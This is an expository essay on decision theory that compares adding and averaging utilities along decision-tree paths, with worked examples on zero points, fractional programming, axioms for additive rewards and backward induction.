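# Adding or averaging utility along a decision tree, and what each rule rewards

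## Decision trees with utility at every node

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision that unfolds in steps. It branches wherever an agent can choose or chance determines what happens next, and each branch continues until nothing more is at stake. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use such trees to work out which course of action is best, given how good the possible results are and how likely each one is. They commonly attach one number, a utility, to each complete route through the tree. One can instead attach a utility to every point along a route and combine these numbers by a rule such as adding or averaging. Adding and averaging rank the options the same way when every route has the same number of points. When routes differ in length, the rankings can differ, which gives the agent different reasons to continue or stop, and to learn bad news or avoid it.

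### The parts of a tree

A traveller at a mountain junction can go home or walk up to a pass, where she will either have a view or be in cloud, depending on the weather.

```
                      walk                    clear (3/4)
junction [2] ----+-----------> pass [1] ----+-----------> view [8]
  choice         |              chance      |
                 |                          | fog (1/4)
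                 |                          +-----------> cloud [0]
                 |
                 | go home
                 +-----------> home [5]
```

Each named point is a node. The agent picks the branch at a choice node (the junction), while each branch at a chance node (the pass) has a probability. View, cloud and home are end nodes, where she reaches an outcome. A path is a complete route from the first node to an end node, so this tree has three: junction–home, junction–pass–view and junction–pass–cloud. A plan specifies what the agent does at every choice node she may reach. This tree has a single choice node with two branches, so there are two plans. "Go home" leads to one path for certain, and "walk" leads to the view with probability 3/4 and to the cloud with probability 1/4.

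The numbers in brackets are node utilities, which measure how good it is to be at each node, leaving aside whatever may come next. The pass gets a 1 because it is cold and windy, even though the next step probably leads to the best thing in the tree. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, makes the same distinction between "reward" (what the agent gets for being in a state) and "value" (what it can expect to collect from that state onwards).

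The two are easy to mix up because some trees do assign numbers to prospects. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) deals with trees that a reasoner of limited powers has to cut short. The reasoner has no final consequence to evaluate at the cut, so they use a subjective evaluation instead. The paper cites the search algorithms of recent chess programs as an example. Because such an evaluation stands in for everything below the cut, adding it to the utilities of the nodes below would count the same goods twice.

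### One number for the path, or one for each node

Standard decision theory uses one utility per path, found by comparing gambles, and doesn't need the numbers in brackets. Poole and Mackworth's textbook shows how this works in its section *One-Off Decisions*. A delivery robot has to reach the mail room and may fall down the stairs on the way. It can wear pads, which make a fall less severe but add weight, and it can take a longer route, on which a fall is less likely. With two options for each choice, and an accident that either happens or doesn't, there are eight paths.

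Give the best of these paths a utility of 100 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other path, look for the gamble between best and worst that the agent would regard as equally good. In the textbook's example, wearing the pads, going the short way and falling is as good as a 35% chance of the best path and a 65% chance of the worst, so its utility is 35. The same trip without the fall gets 95. A plan's expected utility is then

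EU(plan) = Σ P(path | plan) × u(path),

where the sum runs over all the paths that the plan may lead to. If the chance of a fall on the short way were one in five (a figure chosen here only for the arithmetic), "pads, short way" would come to 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The best plan is the one with the highest such figure.

The 35 in this calculation represents only a preference, so it has no parts to add or average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* fits this reading. It starts from preferences between prospects, where to prefer one option to another is roughly to find it more desirable or choice-worthy.

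A theory of this sort can take into account more than where the agent ends up. Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* distinguishes two versions of it. In one, the outcome is just the final result, such as whether the player wins a game of chess. In the other, the outcome is the final stage together with its whole history, so a player can prefer one victory to another because of a novel position at move 23. Schwarz favours the second version. On his account, the utility of a sequence measures how much the agent prefers that sequence to others, and we don't have to assume that it splits into separate contributions from its stages.

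The rival approach, which Schwarz describes as popular in AI, does assume that utility splits by stage. Each stage yields some utility of its own, and the sequence is worth the sum. The third edition of Poole and Mackworth's book presents it this way in *Decision Processes*, where an agent receives a reward at each step and has to combine the rewards into one value. The section lists three criteria, including total reward and average reward. Which sequence is best depends on the rule for combining rewards and on when one stops counting, as an exercise in the accompanying slides (Poole and Mackworth 2023) illustrates. The exercise compares several endless sequences of weekly payments, including a million dollars in the first week and nothing afterwards, a thousand dollars every week, and a payment that starts at one dollar and rises by a dollar each week. By running total, the steady thousand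 draws level with the million after 1,000 weeks, and the rising sequence draws level with the steady one after 1,999.

Node utilities are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Ten successive two-way branchings make 1,024 paths, and few people could rank them all. Assigning a utility to each kind of situation and using a rule to combine those utilities is far easier. Node utilities also help when nobody knows how long the sequence will be. An earlier edition of the same textbook, in its own section called *Decision Processes*, uses the term "indefinite horizon" for problems in which the agent will eventually stop but doesn't know in advance after how many steps. Assigning utilities to whole paths in such a problem would require utilities for paths of every possible length.

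A rule for combining node utilities is a way to calculate u(path), so the two approaches are closer than they look. The total rule sets u(path) to the sum of the path's node utilities, and the average rule divides that sum by the number of nodes. Either value can be used in the expected utility formula above. But both rules require a path's utility to depend on its node utilities in a fixed way, which the whole-path approach does not. Schwarz thinks this commitment is a bad one. He objects that adding favours a very long, barely tolerable life over a short and happy one, and that averaging has problems of its own.

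### Two operations called averaging

*Making decisions* (2025), a course text, defines expected utility as a weighted average over all possible outcomes, with their probabilities as the weights. "Average" can therefore mean either this weighting across outcomes or the averaging of utility along a path through the tree. A small example from an online discussion shows how easily one can hide the other.

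In 2020 Bob Jacobs drew a decision tree to make sense of the "hinge of history", the idea that people at some times have an unusual amount of influence over the future. Each node is a year, with two options for the next, until all life ends after the third year. The first year has a utility of 1 and can lead to a year with 3 or a year with 2. The year with 3 can lead to one with 0 or 6, and the year with 2 can lead to one with 7 or 8.

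| Path | Total |
|---|---|
| 1-2-8 | 11 |
| 1-2-7 | 10 |
| 1-3-6 | 10 |
| 1-3-0 | 4 |

Jacobs ranks the paths by adding up the utilities along each one. He first points out that a short-sighted agent, who chooses the best next year, picks the option with utility 3 and so misses the best path.

He also had a question about risk, which he had put to readers in an earlier post. Should one steer towards the cluster of branches with the highest average utility, or the one with the highest possible utility? In this tree, both rules lead to the 2 if the branches within each cluster are equally likely. The cluster behind the 2 averages 10.5, compared with 7 behind the 3, and it also contains the best path, at 11. If the 6 were a 9, the path 1-3-9 would total 13, the highest figure in the tree, but the average behind the 3 would still be only 8.5. The best-case rule would then lead to the 3, while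 the average rule would still lead to the 2.

Emma Abele answered that when the branches are equally likely, one should take the highest average, or expected value. Jacobs was not convinced that the question has one correct answer. He wondered about using the median or the mode, and proposed going by whatever most people want.

Part of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who controls the second step. Suppose the agent who moves first will also make the next choice, and can rely on herself to make it well. Then both later nodes are choice nodes, and the 0 behind the 3 doesn't matter because no sensible plan leads there. She should compare the best cases, which are 11 against 10 in Jacobs's original numbers and 11 against 13 in the altered ones. If chance determines the second step, expected utility requires the average. Successive years, or generations, fall somewhere in between. Schwarz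 accepts the answer he reports as the most popular in the literature, which is that an agent should treat her future self as she would treat another agent. She then has to predict the later choice and give it a probability, much as she would for the weather.

All of this concerns how to compare branches. The numbers used, 11, 4 and the two 10s, are each the worth of a complete path, which Jacobs got by adding the utilities of its nodes. He could have divided each total by three. The order would have stayed the same, because every path in the tree has three nodes, and his question about averages and best cases would have remained. How to combine the nodes along one path is a separate question, and we can't settle it by deciding how to compare branches.

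The two operations also differ in structure. The probabilities of a plan's paths always add up to one, so dividing its branches more finely does not in itself make the plan better or worse. For example, splitting the fog in the traveller's tree into light fog and thick fog, each with a probability of 1/8 and a utility of 0, leaves the expected utility of walking unchanged. The choice between a total and an average therefore doesn't arise across paths. The nodes along a path have no such weights. The agent passes through all of them, and each further node adds a term to the sum, so whether to divide by the number of nodes is an open choice.

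People can make the same mistake with persons instead of nodes. In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Phil Goetz argued that anyone who maximises expected utility has strong reason to be an average utilitarian, who judges a population by the average utility of its members. He relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives expected utility from four axioms about preferences between gambles. An agent who obeys the axioms doesn't mind whether two equally likely future selves get utilities of 10 and 0 or 5 each, and Goetz thought this was the same judgement an average utilitarian makes about two persons.

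Wei Dai replied that one of the axioms, independence, does not carry over from gambles to people. It requires that an agent who prefers A to B still prefers A after mixing each with the same chance of C. This is plausible for gambles, where C happens instead of A or B, but people exist alongside each other. Someone who dislikes a wide gap between the best off and the worst off may reverse her preference between two groups once the same third person joins both. Another commenter noted that the dispute between total and average only arises when the number of people can change. In both respects, the nodes of a path are more like people than like branches, because all of them occur and their number can vary.

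### When a choice changes the number of nodes

Jacobs takes up the second question in a separate post on *timeline utilitarianism*. In the example, somebody with a utility of 2 is about to die and can either just die or die while creating another person, who will have a utility of 1. The first option gives a timeline with a single moment, worth 2. The other gives a timeline with two moments, worth 2 + 1 = 3 if one adds and (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5 if one averages, so adding favours creating the person while averaging favours just dying. Jacobs remarks that people who argue about total and average utilitarianism usually assume that utility adds up over time, without noticing that there is a choice to make.

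The two rules also disagree about the traveller's choice, which involves chance. Going home gives the path 2-5, with a total of 7 and an average of 3.5. Walking gives 2-1-8 (total 11) with probability 3/4 and 2-1-0 (total 3) with probability 1/4, so the expected total is 9. Since both walking paths have three nodes, the expected average is 9 ÷ 3 = 3. She should therefore walk under the total rule (9 against 7) but go home under the average rule (3.5 against 3). Both calculations use the same node utilities and weight the branches by the same probabilities.

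Suppose the road home gets its own node, with a utility of 1. The path becomes 2-1-5, with a total of 8 and an average of about 2.7, so walking ranks higher under both rules. This changes which moments are listed, but not the traveller's options. Jacobs saw a version of this problem in his own model, which needs time to be divided into clear ticks. He admitted that his argument that an early end can be better than a late one might fail, depending on what a tick is. That argument relied on a tree in which the path 1-2-402 ends one tick before the others and still has the highest total. In the example of the dying person, he mentions that some would count non-existence as zero utility. Adding a zero for the empty second moment lowers the single-moment timeline's average from 2 to 1, which reverses the ranking under the average rule.

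The two rules should therefore be compared by what each rewards when a choice can change how many nodes an agent passes through or how many are counted.

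## How the two rules rank the same paths

Let a path have T nodes with utilities u₁, u₂, …, u_T. Then

total = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T

average = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T) / T.

When every path has the same T, as in Jacobs's tree, dividing by T doesn't change the order of the paths. It doesn't change the order of plans either, because a plan's expected average is then its expected total divided by T. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *Average Utility Maximization*, call sums and averages the two most common ways of evaluating a sequence. Economists often use a more general sum, in which each position has its own utility function. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, point out that requiring all positions to count alike turns any such sum into average utility, which for a fixed length is total utility divided by that length.

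The two rules can agree even when paths differ in length. Dividing by T doesn't change a total's sign, so a path with a positive total beats one with a negative total under both rules. If both totals are positive, the rules can disagree only when the longer path has the higher total, because dividing a larger total by a smaller T always gives a higher average. If both totals are negative, the rules can disagree only when the longer path has the lower total. For example, a single node at −6 beats three nodes at −5 each under the total rule (−6 to −15) but loses under the average rule (−6 to −5).

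### One more node

Suppose a path with T nodes and an average of A can continue to one more node, with utility v. The total changes by v, so it rises if v is above zero. The new average is (T × A + v) / (T + 1), and subtracting A gives the change:

change in average = (v − A) / (T + 1).

The average therefore rises if v is above the average so far.

Say the traveller has reached the view, on the path 2-1-8, and can stop at a hut with a utility of 3 on her way down. The hut raises her total from 11 to 14 but lowers her average from about 3.7 to 3.5. The same happens with any node whose utility is between zero and the average so far, if that average is positive. If the average is negative, a node with a utility between it and zero raises the average and lowers the total.

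The hut always adds 3 to the total, but its effect on the average depends on her average so far and the length of the path. After the foggy walk, 2-1-0, the hut raises her average from 1 to 1.5. The effect would be smaller on a longer path with the same average, since the formula divides by T + 1. After 99 nodes, one more node moves the average by only a hundredth of the gap between v and A.

Because of this dependence on the past, a node that two paths share can reverse their ranking by average. A single node at 10 has a higher average than three nodes at 9 each. If both paths are preceded by a node at 0, which the agent must pass through whichever path she takes, the averages become 5 and 6.75, and the three nodes rank higher. The totals stay at 10 and 27. This reversal requires paths of different lengths, because a shared node contributes the same amount to the averages of paths of equal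 length.

### Where the scale puts its zero

Now add a constant c to every node utility. The total of a path with T nodes changes by cT, while its average changes by c. All averages move by the same amount and keep their order, but the totals of long paths move further than those of short ones. If two paths have totals S₁ and S₂ and lengths T₁ and T₂, the gap between their totals becomes

(S₁ − S₂) + c(T₁ − T₂).

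Whenever the lengths differ, some value of c closes this gap, and going past that value reverses the ranking.

Schwarz compares a life of eleven stages at 1 with a life of one stage at 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 against 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage changes the totals to −11 and 8, so the short life ranks higher. Subtracting 0.1 makes the totals equal at 9.9, and subtracting anything more reverses the original ranking. The short life has the higher average both before and after 2 is subtracted, by 10 to 1 and then by 8 to −1, a gap of 9 each time.

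Temperature behaves in the same way. The warmer of two holidays has the higher average temperature on any of the usual scales, but which one has the higher sum of daily temperatures can depend on the scale. In Celsius, a week at 12 degrees has a higher sum than a fortnight at 5 degrees (84 against 70), but in Fahrenheit the fortnight has the higher sum (574 against about 375).

Standard utility theory provides a scale with an arbitrary zero point, like Celsius. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, restate von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that utilities derived from comparing gambles are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so one can multiply them all by a positive number and add any constant without changing the preferences they represent. The delivery robot's worst path could as well have had a utility of −50 instead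 of 0. When the agent weights branches by their probabilities, which add up to one, adding a constant to every path's utility changes every plan's expected utility by that constant and leaves their ranking the same. When the agent sums utility over nodes, the constant is added once per node, so it changes longer paths' totals by more. The total rule therefore needs zero to be the utility at which a further node makes a path neither better nor worse.

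Kothiyal and colleagues show that comparing paths of equal length can measure every difference in utility as precisely as one likes, for both adders and averagers. Their procedure takes a good outcome, a bad one and one in between, and compares 100 copies of the middle outcome with a sequence of 100 that mixes good and bad. If 35 good outcomes are too few to match the 100 middle ones and 36 are enough, the middle outcome's utility lies between 35% and 36% of the way from bad to good. Longer sequences give a more precise estimate. But comparing paths of equal length can't show where zero utility lies, so it can't show whether the bad outcome is worse than no further node at all.

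Comparing paths of different lengths requires a further principle, and the two rules use different ones. The averager can repeat the paths until they are equally long. Schlechta (2007), in *A remark on utility streams*, suggests repeating a sequence of length 2 three times and a sequence of length 3 twice. The traveller's way home then becomes 2-5-2-5-2-5, with a sum of 21, and her clear walk becomes 2-1-8-2-1-8, with a sum of 22. Each sum is six times the path's average, which is 3.5 for the way home and about 3.7 for the clear walk.

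The method is only sound if going through the same sequence again makes it neither better nor worse. Schlechta takes this as an axiom. Kothiyal and colleagues call it replication equivalence, and identify it as the condition that separates average from additive utility. Their theorem combines it with four others, all of which additive utility satisfies as well:

- the agent can rank all sequences consistently;
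- the order of the outcomes makes no difference;
- a shared outcome doesn't affect the ranking of two sequences of equal length;
- enough repetitions of an advantage outweigh any fixed disadvantage.

An agent meets all five conditions if and only if she ranks sequences by the average of some utility function. The level and unit of that function are arbitrary.

The adder pads the shorter path with neutral nodes instead. The way home becomes 2-5-z, where z is whatever utility she regards as neutral. If z is 0, the clear walk scores higher, 11 to 7, but if z is 4, the two tie. Kothiyal and colleagues use padding as a step in their proof, treating an arbitrary outcome as neutral to obtain an additive ranking. With a different outcome, the same preferences between equally long sequences would have given a different additive ranking, whereas repetition gives only one average ranking. Unlike the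 averager, the adder therefore has to decide which utility is neutral, and for human lives that is a moral judgement.

### Averaging as adding from a higher zero

The two rules are nevertheless closely related, through the ratio rule. This rule values a plan at E[S] / E[T], its expected sum of node utilities divided by its expected number of nodes. Let g be the highest ratio that any plan attains. No plan has a ratio above g, so multiplying by E[T], which is positive, gives

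E[S] − g × E[T] ≤ 0

for every plan, with equality exactly for those whose ratio is g. The left-hand side subtracts g once for every node the agent expects to pass. It is therefore the expected sum of (u − g) along the path. A plan that maximises the ratio rule also maximises this sum, and the maximum is zero.

Someone can maximise the ratio by adding utilities if she moves her zero point up to g. Every node with a utility below g then lowers a path's total, even if it is pleasant.

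The result comes from fractional programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with quotients. Dinkelbach (1967) built an algorithm on it in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*. He credited the underlying theorem to a paper Jagannathan published the year before, and gave a somewhat simpler proof. In *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*, Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976) state the theorem in both directions for positive denominators: a number is the best ratio if and only if subtracting that number times the denominator from the numerator gives a maximum of 0.

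In an example tree, the only choice is at the first node, which has a utility of 3 and leads to three paths.

| Path | Node utilities | Total | Average | Sum of (u − 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3-9 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 3-5-6 | 14 | 4.67 | −4 |
| Long | 3-6-6-5-5-5 | 30 | 5 | −6 |

Each plan leads to one path for certain, so the ratio rule and the average rule give the same figures here. They can differ when there are chance events, because the average rule divides along each path before taking the expectation. The long path has the highest total and the short path has the highest average, so g is 6. With the zero point at 6, the short path also has the highest sum, because each 5 on the long path now subtracts 1 and each 6 adds nothing.

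Subtracting g (here 6) from the utility u at every node and adding up the results ranks the same path first as averaging does, but it can rank the other paths differently. The long path has a higher average than the middle one, but its sum of (u − 6) is lower because its average shortfall from 6, though smaller, is added over more nodes.

The agent needs to know g before she can subtract it, so Dinkelbach's method starts from a guess. Suppose she guesses 5, the ratio of the long path. Subtracting 5 from every node gives sums of 2 for the short path, −1 for the middle one and 0 for the long one. Since the short path's sum is above zero, 5 can't be the best ratio. She next tries the short path's ratio, which is 6. Subtracting 6 gives the last column of the table, where the highest sum is zero, so g is 6 and she can stop.

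Engineers use this step on much larger problems. *Timely CPU Scheduling for Computation-intensive Status Updates* (2025) applies it to a decision process whose stages vary in duration, and searches for the value at which the best expected difference is zero. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (2025) lists three conditions for the method: the options form a compact and connected set, the numerator and denominator are continuous, and the denominator is positive. The three plans in the table do not form a connected set, but the proof above requires only that some plan attains the best ratio and that the expected number of nodes is positive. Both are true of any finite tree.

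The adder's zero is a judgement about nodes and stays where it is when new options appear, whereas the moved zero point, g, depends on everything the agent could do. If the table had a fourth path, 3-13, with an average of 8, g would rise to 8. Each 6 on the long path would then count as −2, although nothing about those nodes had changed. Adding a constant to every node utility raises g by the same constant and leaves every (u − g) as it was. This is why a maximiser of the ratio can get her zero point from her options and needs none from outside.

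Subtracting g makes most sense for an agent who starts a new sequence whenever one ends, such as a foraging animal that leaves one patch for the next. Such an agent could have spent each node of the current sequence earning g elsewhere.

### Axioms for adding

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them. Their question comes from reinforcement learning, where a common assumption is that a sum of rewards can express any goal. They attach rewards to steps between states rather than to the states themselves, which makes little difference here.

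Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms alone give each path a utility of its own, with no connection between one path and another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add an axiom they call memorylessness. It says that if an agent prefers one continuation to another, she still prefers it after any earlier history that leads to the same state. This is less than one needs for a sum. It yields

u(step, then rest) = r + m × u(rest),

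where r is the reward for the step and m is a positive multiplier, which can differ from step to step. The reason is the same freedom of scale that caused the trouble with the zero point. The agent ranks the possible continuations in the same way before and after the step, so the two sets of utilities represent the same preferences. They can then differ only by a constant and a positive factor, and these are r and m.

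The average rule fails this test. In the earlier example, it ranked a single 10 above three 9s, but ranked the 10 below them when a 0 came before each. An averager can't tell which continuation is better unless she remembers how long her path has been and how good it was.

A plain sum requires m always to be 1, which takes a stronger axiom, additivity. Memorylessness allows one to swap the earlier history when comparing two continuations. Additivity allows the same swap even when the continuations are only one branch of a gamble and the other branches differ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that the axiom is hard to interpret, but one step of their proof has a consequence that is easier to understand. Additivity requires the agent to be indifferent between a fair coin toss that gives either both of two goods or neither, and one that gives one good on heads and the other on tails.

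Suppose one fair coin toss gives someone either both a good dinner and a concert or neither, while another gives her just one of the two. Many sensible people wouldn't be indifferent between these tosses, and might well choose the second to be sure of getting something. The average rule also ranks the second toss higher, but not because it penalizes risk. Suppose the first node has a utility of 0 and each good adds a node with a utility of 6. A path with both goods has an average of 4 and a path with neither has an average of 0, so the first toss has an expected average of 2. A path with one good has an average of 3, so the second toss has an expected average of 3. The total rule ranks the tosses equally, because each has an expected total of 6.

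Earlier results of this kind in economics, such as Debreu's from 1959, assume that any outcome at one stage can be combined with any outcome at the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that this isn't true of paths. For example, the traveller can't have the view without having been at the pass.

Their theorem also shows how an adder can set her zero point. The paths they compare include an empty one, on which the agent takes no step. They give it a utility of 0, which fixes the rewards except for their unit. A reward is then positive exactly when the agent would rather take the step and stop than stop at once. So the zero point reflects a preference between paths of different lengths, which can't be inferred from choices among equally long paths. The theorem also treats stopping at once as equally good in every state, which is a substantial assumption if some states are much better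 places to stop than others.

A still stronger axiom covers agents who care only about where they start and end, as in chess. The utility of a path is then the last state's value minus the first state's. Adding doesn't reward length here, since a climb from 0 to 12 is worth 12 whether it takes two steps or six. Averaging over the steps would give 6 for the quick climb and 2 for the slow one, so only the averager has a reason to care about length.

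Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, derives almost the same formula from preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a state together with a plan for the future. He avoids starting from preferences between finished paths because people often judge what happened partly by what could have happened instead, and such judgements may violate the independence axiom. He assumes the usual axioms plus dynamic consistency, which requires a person's preferences today about tomorrow's choices to match the preferences they will have tomorrow. The result is again a reward plus a multiplier times the value of what follows. The multiplier may vary with the state and the action, so this formula isn't a plain sum either.

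Pitis also shows that the formula can fail when an agent has more than one aim. In his example, an agent can work or play in each period. Play is worth 0.5, and each period of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value per period. Adding the two aims gives 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, 3.18 for playing twice and then working, and 1.00 for playing forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same choice with the same numbers, so she plays again, and she ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four options. Pitis proves that no single reward-and-multiplier formula can in general combine aims with different discount rates, unless the reward can depend on the agent's past actions. In the example, a second period of play would have to bring a smaller reward than the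 first.

If a node's utility can depend on what came before it, sums of utilities can represent any preferences, including Schwarz's. Only one route leads to each node in a decision tree, so one could give every end node the utility of its whole path and every other node 0. But adding would then save no work, since one would still have to find a number for every path. Additivity is a substantive claim only if a node of a given kind, such as an hour in the hut, has the same utility wherever it occurs.

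## Where in the tree the average is taken

When a plan involves chance, "the average over nodes" can mean several numbers. For example, a plan might lead to one node with utility 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to nine nodes with utility 1 each. The chance event itself doesn't count as a node here, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each path, then weight by probability: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 | 9.1 |
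| Divide the expected sum by the expected number of nodes: 9.9 / 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Average all ten nodes in the diagram: (10 + 9) / 10 | 1.9 |

The average rule gives 9.1, the average utility per node that the agent can expect on her path. The ratio rule gives 5.5, the average utility of all the nodes she would pass through if she followed the plan many times. In 1,000 runs, she would pass through about 900 nodes at 10 and 900 at 1, because each of the 100 bad runs has nine nodes.

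The ratio rule weights each path by its probability times its length. The bad path has a probability of only 0.1, but it accounts for half of the nodes the agent expects to pass, so it gets half the weight. In general, the ratio rule's figure minus the average rule's figure equals the covariance of path average and path length divided by the expected length. The covariance is negative when long paths tend to have low averages. Here it is −6.48, and dividing by the expected length of 1.8 gives the gap of −3.6.

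A gap this large can change a choice. The ratio rule ranks a guaranteed path with one node at 7 above the gamble (7 against 5.5), while the average rule ranks it below (7 against 9.1). The average rule seems better for someone who will follow the plan once, since she has a 90% chance of a path with every node at 10. Someone who starts again whenever a path ends will spend half her nodes at 1, so she has more reason to use the ratio rule.

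The figure of 1.9 is the expected utility of a node picked at random from the diagram. It can't guide a choice, because it ignores probability. It would be 1.9 whether the chance of the single 10 was one in a thousand or 999 in a thousand. It also changes if someone draws the good branch as two branches with a probability of 0.45 each. The diagram then has eleven nodes with an average of about 2.6, while the other two figures stay at 9.1 and 5.5.

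### Splitting a node

The average rule and the ratio rule both divide by a number of nodes, so they depend on what counts as one node. The traveller's clear walk, 2-1-8, has an average of about 3.7. If someone splits the view into two nodes, before and after lunch, and gives each an 8, the average rises to 4.75. If each gets a 4, so that the two share the original utility, it falls to 2.75. The traveller's day is the same in all three drawings. An adder can avoid the problem by dividing the utility whenever she divides the node, which keeps the total at 11. This doesn't help an averager, because the number of nodes still goes up.

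One remedy is to treat node utility as a rate, meaning how good each hour at the node is, and to weight it by the node's duration d:

average = (d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + d_Tu_T) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T).

If the junction and the pass take an hour each and the view takes two, the walk averages (2 + 1 + 16) / 4 = 4.75. Splitting the view into two one-hour nodes at 8, or 120 one-minute nodes at 8, leaves this unchanged. Merging nodes also leaves the average unchanged if the merged node gets the time-weighted average of its parts. For example, an hour on the road at 1 and three hours at home at 5 make one four-hour node at 4. A chance event that takes no time has a weight of zero, so drawing it as a node doesn't change the average. Weighting by time also removes Jacobs's difficulty about what counts as a tick.

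Weighting utilities by duration works only if the utilities are rates. A win in chess happens in an instant, so it would get a weight of zero. One can instead add the win's utility to the numerator as a lump sum and still divide by the total duration. Biologists do this when they divide the energy in an animal's food by the time the animal took to get it.

Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) give an example in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* that shows how much the average rate of gain can depend on how the items are grouped. They take twelve food items with randomly chosen gains and times, group neighbouring items, calculate each group's rate of gain, and take the unweighted average of those rates.

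| Items in each group | Unweighted average of the rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 0.90 |

Most of the difference comes from one item that gains 6.09 in 0.30 units of time, a rate of about 20. When this item forms its own group, it contributes about half of the 3.29. Weighting each group's rate by its duration would give 0.90 in every row.

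Each group could also be a whole path. The average rule then gives 3.29 if every item ends a path and 0.90 if all twelve belong to one path, while the ratio rule gives 0.90 either way. Duration weights within a path don't remove this difference, because the average rule still counts a short path as heavily as an equally probable long one. Anyone using the average rule therefore has to decide where one path stops and the next begins.

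### Averaging from the start or from here on

Suppose an agent passes a first node at 0 and can then take either one node at 6 or two nodes at 5.

| | One node at 6 | Two nodes at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole path | 3 | 3.33 |
| Average of the nodes still ahead | 6 | 5 |
| Total of the whole path | 6 | 10 |

At the start, an averager plans to take the two 5s. If she averages only what lies ahead of her, as in the version Schwarz discusses, she changes her mind after the first node and takes the 6. She switches only because the 0 has dropped out of the average; she has learned nothing new, and her node utilities are the same.

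An agent who foresees the switch has a reason to prevent it, even if doing so lowers her utility at the first node. She would accept −0.5 instead of 0 there to make the 6 unavailable, because −0.5, 5 and 5 average 3.17, while 0 and 6 average 3. She would accept any loss smaller than 1 at that node. An adder has no such reason, because the two 5s have the higher total both before and after the first node.

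The averager can avoid the reversal by still counting the nodes behind her, but her past then affects her choice, as it did between the single 10 and the three 9s. The 6 gives the higher average if the first node has a utility above 2, and the two 5s do if it is below 2. So two people with the same options may have to choose differently because one had a good morning and the other a bad one. If the bad morning is a first node at 0, the longer path has the higher average because two 5s dilute the 0 more than one 6 does.

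The cut-off rises as the agent's past gets longer. After T nodes with an average of A, she should take the 6 if A is above 4 − 2/T. The cut-off is 3 after two nodes and 3.8 after ten, and it approaches 4 because the two 5s add one more node and 4 more units of utility than the 6 does. After a long path, she is in effect deciding whether an extra node at 4 would raise her average.

Someone who wants her life as a whole to have a high average might accept this. But it is odd for a choice about this evening to depend on how good her childhood was, when her childhood doesn't affect what the evening will be like.

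### Working backwards from the ends

The dependence on the past also affects how one can solve a tree. The usual method, backward induction, works from the last choices back to the first. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, illustrate it with a walk in the Lake District. The walker may take a waterproof or leave it at home, and can first buy a newspaper to see the forecast. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, the walk is worth 5 in rain and 20 if it stays dry. The newspaper forecasts rain with probability 0.6. The probability of rain is 0.7 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a dry forecast.

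After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof has an expected utility of 11.5, against 9.5 for leaving it. After a dry forecast, leaving it is better, by 17 to 14. The walker can replace each of these choices with the higher of its two expected utilities. Buying the newspaper is then worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, minus the price. Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof and leaving it both have an expected utility of 12.5, so she should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2. She never has to compare all six of her plans. According to Huntley and Troffaes, backward induction with expected utility always agrees with a comparison of whole plans if the probabilities are non-zero.

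Backward induction relies on replacing everything beyond a choice with one number, and a path average can't serve as that number. In the example with the first node at 0, the last choice is between one node at 6 and two nodes at 5, with averages of 6 and 5. Backward induction chooses the 6, which gives a path with an average of 3 when 3.33 was available. The result is wrong even when there is no choice to make, because replacing two nodes at 5 with a single 5 turns 0-5-5 into 0-5 and lowers the average from 3.33 to 2.5.

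The averager can fix the method by keeping a running sum and a count of the nodes so far, and dividing only at the end. She arrives at the choice with a sum of 0 and a count of 1. Taking the 6 gives her a sum of 6 and a count of 2, while taking the two 5s gives her a sum of 10 and a count of 3. The corrected method is easy to apply in a fully drawn tree, because she can write each path's average at its end node and then work backwards as the walker does.

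In a companion paper, *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes call a solution subtree perfect if the choices it recommends in a later part of the tree are the ones the agent would make if that part were the whole problem. Their example is someone who can take scones now or go on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If she plans to refuse the scones and have ice cream, she should also choose ice cream when offered only cake and ice cream. When the later part is treated as a separate problem, the average rule passes this test if the end nodes keep their whole-path averages, but fails if that part keeps only its own node utilities. Huntley and Troffaes also prove that subtree perfectness is sufficient but not necessary for backward induction to work, so failing the test doesn't by itself rule the method out. The choice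 between the 6 and the 5s shows that backward induction does fail for averages of the nodes ahead.

Keeping track of the sum and count adds more work when many routes lead to the same situation. Suppose an agent can reach a situation after one to twenty nodes, each with a whole-number utility from 0 to 10, and that what can follow doesn't depend on the route. An agent that adds utilities has to work out its best choice there only once, while one that averages them may have to do so for each of 2,120 combinations of sum and count.

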